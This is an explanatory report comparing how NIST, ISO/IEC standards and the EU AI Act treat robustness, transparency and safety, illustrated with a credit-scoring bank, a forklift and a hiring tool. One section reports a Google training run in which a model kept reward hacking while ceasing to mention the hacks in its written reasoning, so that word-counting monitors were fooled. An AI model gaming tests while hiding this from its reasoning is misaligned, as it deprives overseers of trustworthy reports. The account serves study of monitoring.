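Each regime would treat these results differently. Noise is one of the "variety of circumstances" in the definition that NIST uses, so the bank can enter the 92% in its AI RMF records under "valid and reliable", provided that it names the noise. The 40% belongs under "secure and resilient". ISO/IEC 25059 includes adversarial inputs among the circumstances, so a report on robustness as that standard defines it would be incomplete without the 40%. Under the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, the bank could not rely on the mix alone, since testers have to consider each perturbation separately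 whenever possible. For Article 15, the noise test is evidence under paragraph 4 and the attack test is evidence under paragraph 5. A classifier that misjudges 60% of attacked payslips would be very hard to defend as "resilient" under paragraph 5.

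## What each regime means by transparency

"Transparency" can mean disclosure to customers, to regulators or to the people a system affects, and a company can make one of these disclosures in full while omitting the others. In the bank's case, the lenders that buy its scoring system need to know that its payslip classifier misjudges 60% of attacked scans. A regulator may ask for the same figure, and an applicant who lost a loan over a misread payslip will want to know what went wrong.

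### Five disclosures under one name

AI laws and standards use the word for at least five things, each with its own audience.

| What someone discloses | To whom | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| That AI is involved | The person dealing with it | A lender's chatbot carries a notice that it is a machine |
| Instructions for use | The organisation that uses the system | Lenders receive the scoring system's error rates and limits |
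| Technical documentation | Regulators, and companies that build on a model | The language model's developer describes the model to the bank |
| The reasons for a single output | The person it affects, or the staff who act on it | A refused applicant learns what counted against her |
| A public report | Anyone | The developer publishes the results of its safety tests |

A notice on a chatbot need only be one sentence long. Instructions and documentation take more work, but they mostly cover what the company already knows or can measure. Explaining a single output, such as a refusal, is harder. A company that publishes everything it knows about a system may still be unable to do it, because even the developer may not be able to say how a model with billions of parameters produced a particular score.

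### NIST and ISO/IEC keep information and explanation apart

NIST lists "accountable and transparent" as one characteristic and "explainable and interpretable" as another. Its framework describes transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it, whether or not they know they are interacting with it. Transparency and accountability belong together because nobody can hold an organisation to account for a decision without information about it. NIST uses explainability to mean how a system works, and interpretability to mean what its output means given the system's purpose.

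NIST uses "transparency" for what happened, "explainability" for how the system reached its decision, and "interpretability" for why, including what the result means to the user. Suppose the scoring system gives an application 31 points out of 100 and the lender refuses the loan. A log with the score, the time and the model version shows what happened. A breakdown shows how the system reached the score: existing debts lowered it by 20 points and a short employment history by 12. For interpretability, the loan officer also has to know that a score of 31 means a risk of default above the lender's limit. A company that keeps only the log has evidence of transparency, provided that the people concerned can access it, but no evidence of explainability.

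NIST's *Crosswalk 2*, which compares the AI RMF's concepts with those in Japan's AI guidelines for business, has one row for accountability and transparency and another for explainability and interpretability. Each row refers to seven items of the framework, six of which are the same. The rows differ only in one measurement item, which is 2.8 in the first row and 2.9 in the second. An organisation can therefore write one policy for both pairs but has to measure them separately, and anyone who receives its AI RMF records should look for both measurements.

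ISO/IEC 22989 also defines explainability separately, as a system's capacity to express the important factors behind its results in a way that people can understand. It defines transparency in two senses. An organisation is transparent if it communicates its relevant activities and decisions to stakeholders in an understandable form, and a system is transparent if appropriate information about it is available to the relevant stakeholders. A software company may publish its AI policy and its ethics board's minutes but no performance figures for its product, or it may document the product thoroughly but not disclose its decision to sell it to police forces. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can support a claim of organisational transparency but provides little information about any particular system.

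These definitions are broad enough to cover nearly every disclosure in the table, so they do not determine which ones a company must make. "Appropriate" information could be a one-line notice or an entire training dataset.

A later standard fills in some of the detail. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), or ISO/IEC 12792 for short, sorts the information that someone might disclose into four levels:

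- The context level covers a system's relation to society and the environment, including labour practices.
- The system level covers intended purposes, functional limitations, uses the supplier rules out, and how the supplier tested the system.
- The model level covers the algorithm, the procedure for building the model, and the hardware and computing costs.
- The dataset level covers where the data came from, their biases and how someone prepared them.

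ISO/IEC 12792 is meant to give suppliers, customers, users and regulators a shared vocabulary, and to serve as a basis for later standards on particular technologies, industries or regions. The final draft put to a vote describes two readers with different needs: a customer deciding whether a system suits its situation, and an auditor checking conformity. For the bank, the taxonomy is most useful as a checklist for spotting what the model's developer has left out, such as information on excluded uses. But the standard's scope is to help people identify and address needs for transparency, so a bank that wants particular information should require it in the contract. The European edition was published on 18 November 2025, but publication alone does not make it a harmonised standard.

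### Four articles of the AI Act, with four audiences

Neither the AI Act's list of definitions nor the EU-US list of agreed terms defines transparency. Recital 27 of the Act comes closest, with one sentence that combines traceability, explainability, notices that people are dealing with AI, and information for deployers and affected persons. The binding duties are in separate articles that apply from different dates.

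| Article | Who must disclose | To whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Providers of high-risk systems | Deployers | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 50 | Providers and deployers of certain AI systems | People who interact with a system or meet its output | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by systems already on the market |
| 53 | Providers of general-purpose AI models | The AI Office, national authorities, companies that build on the model; a summary for the public | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
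| 86 | Deployers of most Annex III systems | The person affected by a decision | 2 August 2026, with a complication described below |

Transparency in Article 50 means making people aware of AI use. According to the European Commission's press release *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), providers must design systems so that people know when they are interacting directly with AI, and must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated or manipulated content. Deployers must tell people about deepfakes, about AI-generated text on matters of public interest that has had no human review or editorial control, and about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. The guidelines exempt some standard editing, such as spelling correction. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with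 lower limits for small and medium-sized firms and EU institutions.

Another law firm, Paul, Weiss, points out that these duties apply to AI systems, not models. A lender that builds a chatbot on another company's model therefore cannot leave the notice to the model's developer. Complying requires no insight into the system, so a chatbot that carries the notice but misstates the interest rate still meets the duty to notify. Article 50 also does not cover some encounters with AI, such as when an applicant fills in a form that the scoring system later reads, because the applicant does not interact with the system directly. For such cases, Article 26 will require deployers to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, but only from December 2027.

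The European Commission's *Article 13* concerns transparency to professional readers. It requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply concise, complete, correct and clear instructions. These must cover the system's intended purpose, foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, measures for human oversight and any necessary maintenance. They must also give the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect them. The bank's instructions would have to tell lenders that the classifier's accuracy is 95% on clean scans, 92% on noisy ones and 40% on attacked ones.

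The article's requirement on explaining single outputs is weaker. The instructions must describe the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A provider whose system has no such capability could argue that this item does not apply. The provider would still have to show that lenders can interpret the scores, and a number with no guidance would hardly be enough.

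### Documents for authorities and for companies downstream

The bank built its system on a language model from another company, and Article 53 covers what that company must disclose. The developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence must still publish the summary, but they are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

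The Transparency chapter of the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models offers a voluntary way to meet the documentation duties. Developers that sign it commit to keeping the documentation up to date, providing it to those entitled to it, and protecting its quality and integrity. The chapter includes a form covering the model's architecture and size, its licence, the training process and data, and the computing power and energy used. The form shows which items are for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies.

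The form is unusual among transparency documents because it specifies who can see each item. Little of this information is public. The AI Office and national authorities see their items only on request, and the chapter merely encourages developers to consider publishing information. As a downstream company, the bank receives less than the authorities can. Energy consumption, for instance, is for authorities only. The bank can request further information it needs to understand the model and comply with the Act, and the developer should normally supply it within 14 days. The bank can use what it receives when it writes its own instructions under Article 13, but the form describes the model and doesn't cover how well the scoring system works.

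### The right to an explanation

The European Commission's *Article 86* is the only one of the four provisions that gives a right to the person affected by a decision. Someone can demand an explanation if a deployer makes a decision about them based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers the uses in Annex III except for safety components in critical infrastructure, such as those that help run road traffic or the supply of water, gas and electricity, as the law firm Steptoe explains.

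artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the right starts to apply. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the high-risk rules for Annex III apply only from December 2027, so it is uncertain whether a refused applicant could rely on it before then. A cautious lender would assume that the right applies from August 2026.

The text may allow answers that explain little. A lender might reply that the system scored the application at 31 points, that staff refuse anything under 40, and that the staff member followed the score. That describes the system's role and arguably the main element of the decision, but it doesn't tell the applicant what to dispute. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge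 decisions effectively. On that reading, the lender would have to mention the applicant's debts and employment history.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) similarly lets people subject to certain automated decisions ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, cites an opinion by Advocate General Pikamäe, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, that this includes the reasons for a particular result. In February 2025 the court ruled that an Austrian woman who had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, so a company could disclose its full algorithm and still not have explained its decision.

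Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. It therefore matters most where the GDPR's rules on automated decisions do not apply, for example because a member of staff weighs the score along with other evidence. The lender must give the explanation, although the bank that built the system knows more about it. If the bank's instructions under Article 13 do not cover how to explain a score, the lender may owe the applicant an explanation that it cannot produce.

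### How far seven documents agree

*Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, by Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues in Germany, is the most systematic comparison of these meanings. It covers seven documents: the AI Act, ISO/IEC 22989, the guidelines of the EU's High-Level Expert Group, the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems, an engineering standard on ethics (IEEE 7000), a German specification for describing trustworthiness (VDE SPEC 90012) and a guideline from the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS.

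The study used 24 criteria drawn from the documents themselves. One is whether a document defines transparency or a closely related concept. Three concern the stage of a system's life, from development to retirement. Eleven concern the content of the disclosure, such as training data, known limits or the business interests behind a system, and nine concern the audience. At least two authors read each document and rated it "yes", "no" or "unclear" on each criterion. If they disagreed, a group of at least five, including the original raters, chose the rating, using "unclear" when it could not fully settle the disagreement. A document could get a "yes" without an explicit statement if the intention was plain. For example, IEEE 7000 counts as covering the development stage because it has requirements for data that engineers normally use in training and testing.

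All seven documents treat transparency as important, and all hold that it depends on the audience. Nearly all link it to the explanation of outputs. IEEE 7000, which is about systems in general and not only AI, is the exception. Code, models and training data also appear throughout. The documents diverge on more specific matters:

- The OECD framework, the VDE specification and the Fraunhofer guideline have no clear definition of transparency.
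- Only the AI Act and the VDE specification specifically address regulators and public authorities, and only four of the seven mention testing or auditing organisations.
- Only the AI Act deals explicitly with a company that builds on another company's general-purpose model.
- ISO/IEC 22989 is alone in not naming affected people who don't use the system, and in having no requirement to reveal that a system uses AI. It is also alone in making transparency at the end of a system's life explicit, though without concrete measures.

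Genovesi and colleagues conclude that no two of the documents have a fully compatible conception of transparency, but a difference on one of 24 criteria is enough to make two documents incompatible. Full compatibility matters less to someone who wants to reuse evidence, who only needs the old file to contain what the new regime requires. The detailed results are more useful for that purpose. A transparency file that follows ISO/IEC 22989 may well contain nothing for the refused loan applicant, since that document doesn't identify her as a separate audience. A file for the VDE specification is more likely to contain something for a regulator.

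Genovesi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings rest on judgement, and they don't report how often the first two readers disagreed. The study was a pilot, and its seven documents came out of discussions around Germany's roadmap for AI standards. Most predate the spread of large language models, which helps explain why so few consider companies that build on other companies' models. The study cites NIST's framework but doesn't rate it, and it leaves out developers' own frameworks. It also omits ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 12792, although Genovesi and colleagues recommend examining both by the same method. ISO/IEC 12792, then still a draft, now addresses several of the gaps they found, with material on stakeholder roles and on a model's dependence on other models.

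They also call for a consistent definition, but some of the variety is deliberate, and they attribute it partly to the documents' different purposes. A person talking to a chatbot needs one sentence of disclosure, while an auditor may need a thousand pages. A single definition would have to be as general as the one in ISO/IEC 22989, whereas giving each kind of disclosure its own name would remove most of the confusion.

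### What developers tell the public

When AI companies promise transparency in their frameworks, they usually mean public reports. The main one is the system card or model card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, limits and safety tests. These documents have grown, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages. It has chapters on safeguards, loss of control, and misuse for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and several passages on testing by outsiders. It covers severe risks in depth but doesn't include details such as the error rate on payslips, which a credit-scoring company would need.

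Companies have often been free to decide whether to publish information about their models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google committed to disclosing its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. Fortune (2025) reported that it then released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Google later published one, which an AI governance expert criticised as meagre, and Fortune noted that Meta's card for Llama 4 was similarly brief. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has since made some public reporting compulsory.

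A model card can also include a section that gives readers little information. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* describes part of the training data as "vetted instruction tuning data", together with human preference and tool-use data. Readers learn what type of data Google used, but the description would not help them check a source or a licence.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much AI companies disclose about their models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of training data to the effects of a model after release. A company gets a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. The average score was 40.69 out of 100.

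| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14 each. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did best, perhaps because their customers ask for documentation. Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, doesn't guarantee a high score. DeepSeek and Alibaba both release theirs and scored 32 and 26. The companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models.

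The average had been 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues describe the fall as a reversal of progress. Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team added indicators and made several existing ones harder to meet. Also, only 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%, so the researchers gathered the information on six companies themselves. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. The 2025 scores cover models that the companies have since replaced, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, so they are not firm evidence of practice in December 2026.

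Signatories of the EU code of practice scored slightly higher on the index than other companies. This is weak evidence that they comply with the code's Transparency chapter. The index counts what a company makes public, while the chapter mostly concerns documents for authorities and downstream companies, so a developer could comply fully and still score poorly. For the bank, the most relevant result may be that none of the 13 companies adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with the tests it reports. Without that disclosure, a reader of a system card cannot tell whether a model solved a test or was trained on the answers.

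### When the reasoning stopped matching the behaviour

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text looks like the ideal form of transparency because anyone can read it and it seems to explain a particular output. Developers rely on it to catch reward hacking, in which a model in training earns a good grade without doing the task properly, for instance by tampering with the test that checks its code.

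An accident at Google shows that a model's written reasoning can fail to reflect its behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. In effect, this discouraged the model from mentioning shortcuts. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's longer safety report. Over the course of training, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

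If there were 1,000 hacks at the start, 112 would be silent. If the number of hacks then rose by 26%, in line with the signs in the solutions, there would be 1,260 at the end, and about 459 would be silent, four times as many as before. Someone who monitored hacking only by counting suspicious words would have reported a drop of 61%.

The run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model. But the penalty likely caused the drop in how often the model mentioned its hacks, because in a comparable run where the grading process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. The written reasoning in the penalised run was still of some use, since the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

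A lender would run into the same difficulty if it answered Article 86 requests by passing on a language model's written reasoning. Suppose the reasoning attributes a refusal to the applicant's debts, but the score rises from 31 to 45 points when the lender changes only the home district and scores the application again. The district mattered, and the explanation, however clear, left it out. A single check like this can reveal a missing reason but cannot prove that the explanation is complete, because two facts may affect the score only in combination. Neither Article 13 nor Article 86 requires such a check, so a lender or auditor who receives an explanation as evidence should ask whether anyone has compared it with what the system does.

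## What standards and law mean by safety

The AI Act covers both physical harm and harm to people's rights, so an engineer's report that a system is "safe" may support only part of what the law requires. For example, an explanation that omits the real reason for refusing a loan can keep an applicant from getting it, but most engineering standards would not class this as a safety problem because nobody is physically injured.

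### Safety as tolerable risk

The engineering definition comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, which advises committees on addressing safety in the standards they write. It defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The wording has changed little since the first edition, which defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". Guide 51 is still the base text. A guide on people and machines working together, published in March 2026, supplements it, according to ISS's *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment and risk reduction for collaborative safety system* (2026), a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards body.

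A safe product in this sense still carries some risk. Because the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from every hazard, Guide 51 advises committees to avoid the word where they can and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, give an example that fits the definition. A forklift truck uses AI to detect an imminent collision and apply the emergency brake. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system fails to recognise a person, and the truck doesn't brake. Under Guide 51, the probability of such an accident depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often the hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can still avoid the harm. If people step in front of the trucks 2,000 times a year, the AI misses one person in 1,000, and the driver or the pedestrian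 prevents nine out of ten of the resulting collisions, there will be one accident every five years on average.

Expected collisions = 2,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 0.2 a year, or one every five years

Either barriers that cut the number of crossings to 200 or a detector that misses one person in 10,000 would reduce this to one collision every 50 years. The AI's accuracy is therefore only one part of the safety case, and the same detector could be acceptable in one warehouse but not in another.

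Guide 51 also ranks the ways to reduce risk. Designers should first make the product itself less dangerous, for example by limiting the truck's speed. Guards and protective devices, such as the automatic brake, come second. Warnings and instructions come last and cannot substitute for the other two, since people may not follow them.

### Who decides what is tolerable

Guide 51 describes tolerable risk as the level that people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society", but gives no figure for it. It also lists other considerations, including cost and what is technically achievable. The level needs review when better protection becomes affordable.

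Under Guide 51, a standards committee decides who assesses a product's risks. The committee can assess known hazards itself and write the result into a product standard, such as the force a seat belt clip must withstand. Or it can leave the manufacturer to identify the hazards and judge the remaining risk. A buyer can check a product against the committee's figure, but has to read the manufacturer's reasoning to evaluate a claim of safety based on the manufacturer's own assessment.

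Engineers have several tests for tolerable risk, which can give different results. The British ALARP principle requires a risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, so a company must keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. The French GAMAB principle requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. The German MEM principle compares the added risk with the death rate of the age group least likely to die, and in railway engineering usually allows at most one extra death per 100,000 people a year. A driverless shuttle that killed one in 200,000 regular passengers a year would pass MEM, but it would fail GAMAB if it replaced a tram that killed one in 500,000. It would also fail ALARP if a cheap extra sensor could prevent half the deaths.

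### Functional safety and the place of AI in a machine

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. A forklift's automatic brake is an example, because it must bring the truck to a safe state when someone is in the way. Blunt edges also make the forklift safer, but they aren't part of functional safety because they don't have to perform a function.

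ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, applies this discipline to AI. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its definitions come from IEC 61508, the main functional safety standard, in which harm to people means "physical injury or damage to the health of people". The report ties tolerable risk to the current state of the art, whereas Guide 51 refers to the values of society. These criteria can diverge, for example if the best available detectors miss one person in 1,000. A manufacturer that matches them has reached the state of the art, but the public may still find that miss rate unacceptable.

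Functional safety engineers traditionally deal with random hardware failures, such as a worn-out sensor, and systematic failures, such as a programming mistake that causes the same fault whenever the same conditions recur. Machine learning makes systematic failures harder to find. A forklift's person detector, for example, learns what people look like from training data rather than a written specification, so it can miss someone even when its code is correct. Some functional safety standards forbid AI outright.

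TR 5469 offers an example of how to sort AI by its role:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Forklift example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part of the safety-related system | It detects a person and applies the brake (A1), or only diagnoses faults in the brake (A2) |
| B | Used only while developing that system | It helps engineers write the brake's software |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | It plans routes, and busier routes mean more emergency stops |
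| D | Outside the safety function and reliably separated from it | It predicts when the battery needs charging |

At levels A to C, the scheme assumes that the AI learns only during development. The AI may continue learning in use only at level D.

The scheme also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, such as extra testing, and no known set of methods reduces the risk of Class III technology enough. One product may contain several classes, since the software libraries that run a neural network may be in Class I while the trained network is more likely to be in Class II or III. If the forklift's detector falls into Class III, the manufacturer could let the AI drive and leave the emergency stop to a conventional laser scanner. TR 5469 also covers this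 arrangement.

TR 5469 only gives guidance, but the first part of its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, sets requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from DIN, Germany's standards body. BSI, the British standards body, says a joint working group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing the series. ISS's *Artificial intelligence* records that the third part, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

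### What "under defined conditions" leaves out

NIST took its definition of "safe" from ISO/IEC TS 5723, the vocabulary that also supplied its definition of robustness. TS 5723 defines safety as a property of a system that does not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. The wording comes from a software engineering standard that called safety an "expectation" about a system. Changing "expectation" to "property" makes safety sound more like something a laboratory can measure.

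The definition leaves open who sets the conditions and how broad they must be. Suppose the forklift's manufacturer specifies good lighting and staff in reflective vests. A visitor without a vest walks into the aisle, and the truck hits her. The accident happened outside the defined conditions, so it doesn't contradict the claim that the truck is safe. Under Guide 51 the manufacturer would find that claim harder to defend, because standards must account for reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and it is foreseeable that a visitor will forget a vest.

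Within the defined conditions, though, TS 5723 read literally is stricter than Guide 51 because it makes no allowance for tolerable risk. A truck that hits one person in 50 years, in good light and with everyone wearing vests, has led to a dangerous state and so fails the TS 5723 definition, but it might count as safe under Guide 51. Neither definition implies the other, and a claim of safety under TS 5723, like a claim of robustness, must list the conditions it applies to.

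NIST's framework fills part of the gap. Its measurement item on safety calls for the remaining risk to stay within the organisation's risk tolerance and for the system to fail safely when it operates beyond its knowledge limits. A good set of AI RMF records should therefore cover what the truck does when it encounters something unfamiliar. But NIST lets each organisation set its own tolerance, much as the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 leaves robustness thresholds to the organisation.

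### Safety beside fundamental rights in the AI Act

The AI Act doesn't define safety. It uses the word mostly in the phrase "health, safety or fundamental rights", and three definitions in Article 3 show which harms matter for which purpose. The table follows the law as amended in July 2026, using the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

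| Term | Harms it covers | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | "Harm", which the Act leaves undefined | What providers have to assess and reduce |
| Safety component | Danger to the health and safety of persons, or to property | Whether AI inside a regulated product can be high-risk |
| Serious incident | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | What providers have to report to the authorities |

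The EU AI Act defines risk almost as Guide 51 does, as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. But Article 9, which requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout a system's life, covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. An engineer who uses the Act's definition of risk with Guide 51's definition of harm will leave risks to fundamental rights out of the assessment.

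"Safety component" is much closer to engineering usage, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) brought it closer still. A component now fulfils a safety function only if the provider means it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar ends doesn't meet this test, but any component whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component, whatever its purpose. Software that assigns lifts to floors to shorten waiting times is outside the definition, unless a fault in it could, for instance, move a lift while someone is stepping in. The new paragraphs on this in Article 6 apply from 2 August 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*.

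The forklift is a harder case because the Omnibus took machinery, including its AI safety components, out of the high-risk rules that apply directly. The Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the EU's Machinery Regulation. Ståhl and Romani, both officials of the European Trade Union Confederation, object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain. Manufacturers can follow AI Act standards in the meantime, but a standard cannot create a protection that the law doesn't guarantee. They also fear that a further narrowing of "safety component" could exclude AI-supported braking. The present wording gives some reassurance about braking, since a failed brake plainly endangers people, but it doesn't help with machinery that the direct rules no longer cover.

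The Act treats discrimination separately from safety. Recruitment and credit-scoring systems are high-risk because Annex III lists them, whether or not they contain a safety component. Article 7, on additions to that list, distinguishes "a risk of harm to health and safety" from "an adverse impact on fundamental rights", so the drafters evidently did not regard an impact on rights as a form of safety harm. Article 10 requires providers to look for biases in their data that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them. A provider that does not look for these biases breaches the Act even if its system would pass every test of safety in Guide 51's sense.

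A provider breaches the Act by neglecting these duties. The Act contains no general ban on discriminatory output, which is a matter for equality law, so a provider could meet every requirement of Articles 9 and 10 and still sell a tool whose use amounts to unlawful discrimination. Bias can also be a safety failure. If the forklift's detector misses wheelchair users more often than people on foot, it puts wheelchair users at greater risk of injury because of their disability.

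### Safety and security

TS 5723 defines safety as protecting people and their surroundings from the system, and security as the system's resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts designed to harm or damage it. NIST describes a secure system as one that can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. The AI Act puts attacks under cybersecurity in Article 15, but its definition of risk doesn't depend on whether the cause was deliberate, and Article 9 requires providers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse.

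Safety and security can conflict. A fire door should unlock when the power fails so that people can get out, but a security engineer may want it to stay locked. The two aims also overlap, because tampering with the forklift's camera compromises both its security and a colleague's safety. Functional safety specialists increasingly treat attacks as a possible cause of failure in a protective function, and the TS 22440 series discusses how security threats can affect safety.

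Misuse by a legitimate customer fits the AI Act's cybersecurity provision badly, and it is no easier to classify here. If a chatbot explains to a paying user how to make a nerve agent, that would hardly count as a security failure under TS 5723, and whether it counts as a safety failure depends on the defined conditions. AI developers usually treat such misuse as a safety issue, and their frameworks concentrate on catastrophic risks of this sort.

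### Two safety institutes with new names

Governments have also changed what safety covers. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models, and its early plans included societal effects such as biased outputs. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

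The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Its original mission had included national security, public safety and individual rights. When announcing the change, the Commerce Department directed the center to work with industry on voluntary standards and on testing for demonstrable risks, such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The department also told it to assess foreign AI systems and to guard against burdensome regulation of American technology abroad.

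Both changes removed discrimination from the stated focus, but neither institute adopted the narrow meaning of security in TS 5723, because helping someone build a weapon harms people outside the system. The British institute also launched a fund in July 2025 for research on alignment, which concerns whether AI systems act as people intend even when nobody attacks them. The new names did not change any definition in NIST's framework or ISO/IEC standards. Readers of a test report from either institute should check which risks it covers and shouldn't expect evidence on fairness.

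### A hiring tool that injures nobody

Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to shortlist applicants. Of 200 qualified men and 200 qualified women, it rejects 20% of the men and 60% of the women. This happens without any malfunction or attack, because the tool learned from past hiring decisions to mark people down for career breaks, and more of the women have taken parental leave.

| Definition | Does the harm to the women count? | Reason |
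|---|---|---|
| Safety in Guide 51 | No | No injury, and no damage to health, property or the environment |
| Functional safety in TR 5469 | No | The tool has no equipment to keep in a safe state |
| "Safe" in TS 5723 and NIST's framework | No | Rejection endangers none of the things listed |
| "Fair – with harmful bias managed" in NIST's framework | Yes | Harmful bias can arise without any intent to discriminate |
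| Safety component in the AI Act | No | The tool protects nobody from injury, and its failure injures nobody |
| Risk under Article 9 of the AI Act | Yes | Non-discrimination is a fundamental right |
| Serious incident in the AI Act | Yes, if the rejections infringe equality law | The definition includes infringements of obligations that protect fundamental rights |

Long unemployment can damage a person's health, but engineering committees are unlikely to change the first "no" on that basis, because every job rejection, even a justified one, would then count as a hazard. TR 5469 also defines a wider kind of risk, organisational risk, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. An employer that wants to hire the best candidates is exposed to that risk here. TR 5469 sets this broader sense aside, but ISO/IEC 42001 uses it, so a certified management system may well deal with hiring bias while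 a functional safety assessment ignores it.

The supplier could truthfully state that the tool is "safe as defined by NIST". An employer that wants evidence about how the tool treats women needs the AI RMF records on fairness, a heading under which NIST distinguishes systemic, statistical and human-cognitive bias. Under the AI Act, the supplier can't avoid the high-risk rules by describing the shortlist as preparation for a human decision. The exception for preparatory tasks never applies to systems that profile people, and a tool that scores applicants on their working lives almost certainly profiles them.

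Whether the rejections count as a serious incident is less certain. A gap of this size isn't automatically unlawful, because EU equality law allows a neutral rule that disadvantages one group if the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Still, an employer would struggle to defend a rule that excludes so many qualified women. The definition also requires an "incident or malfunctioning", and this tool did what it had learned to do. But the item on fundamental rights has no severity threshold, whereas harm to health or property must be "serious" to count. The pattern is also harder to notice than a forklift accident in the warehouse, because each rejected woman sees only her own rejection until someone compares the figures for men and women.

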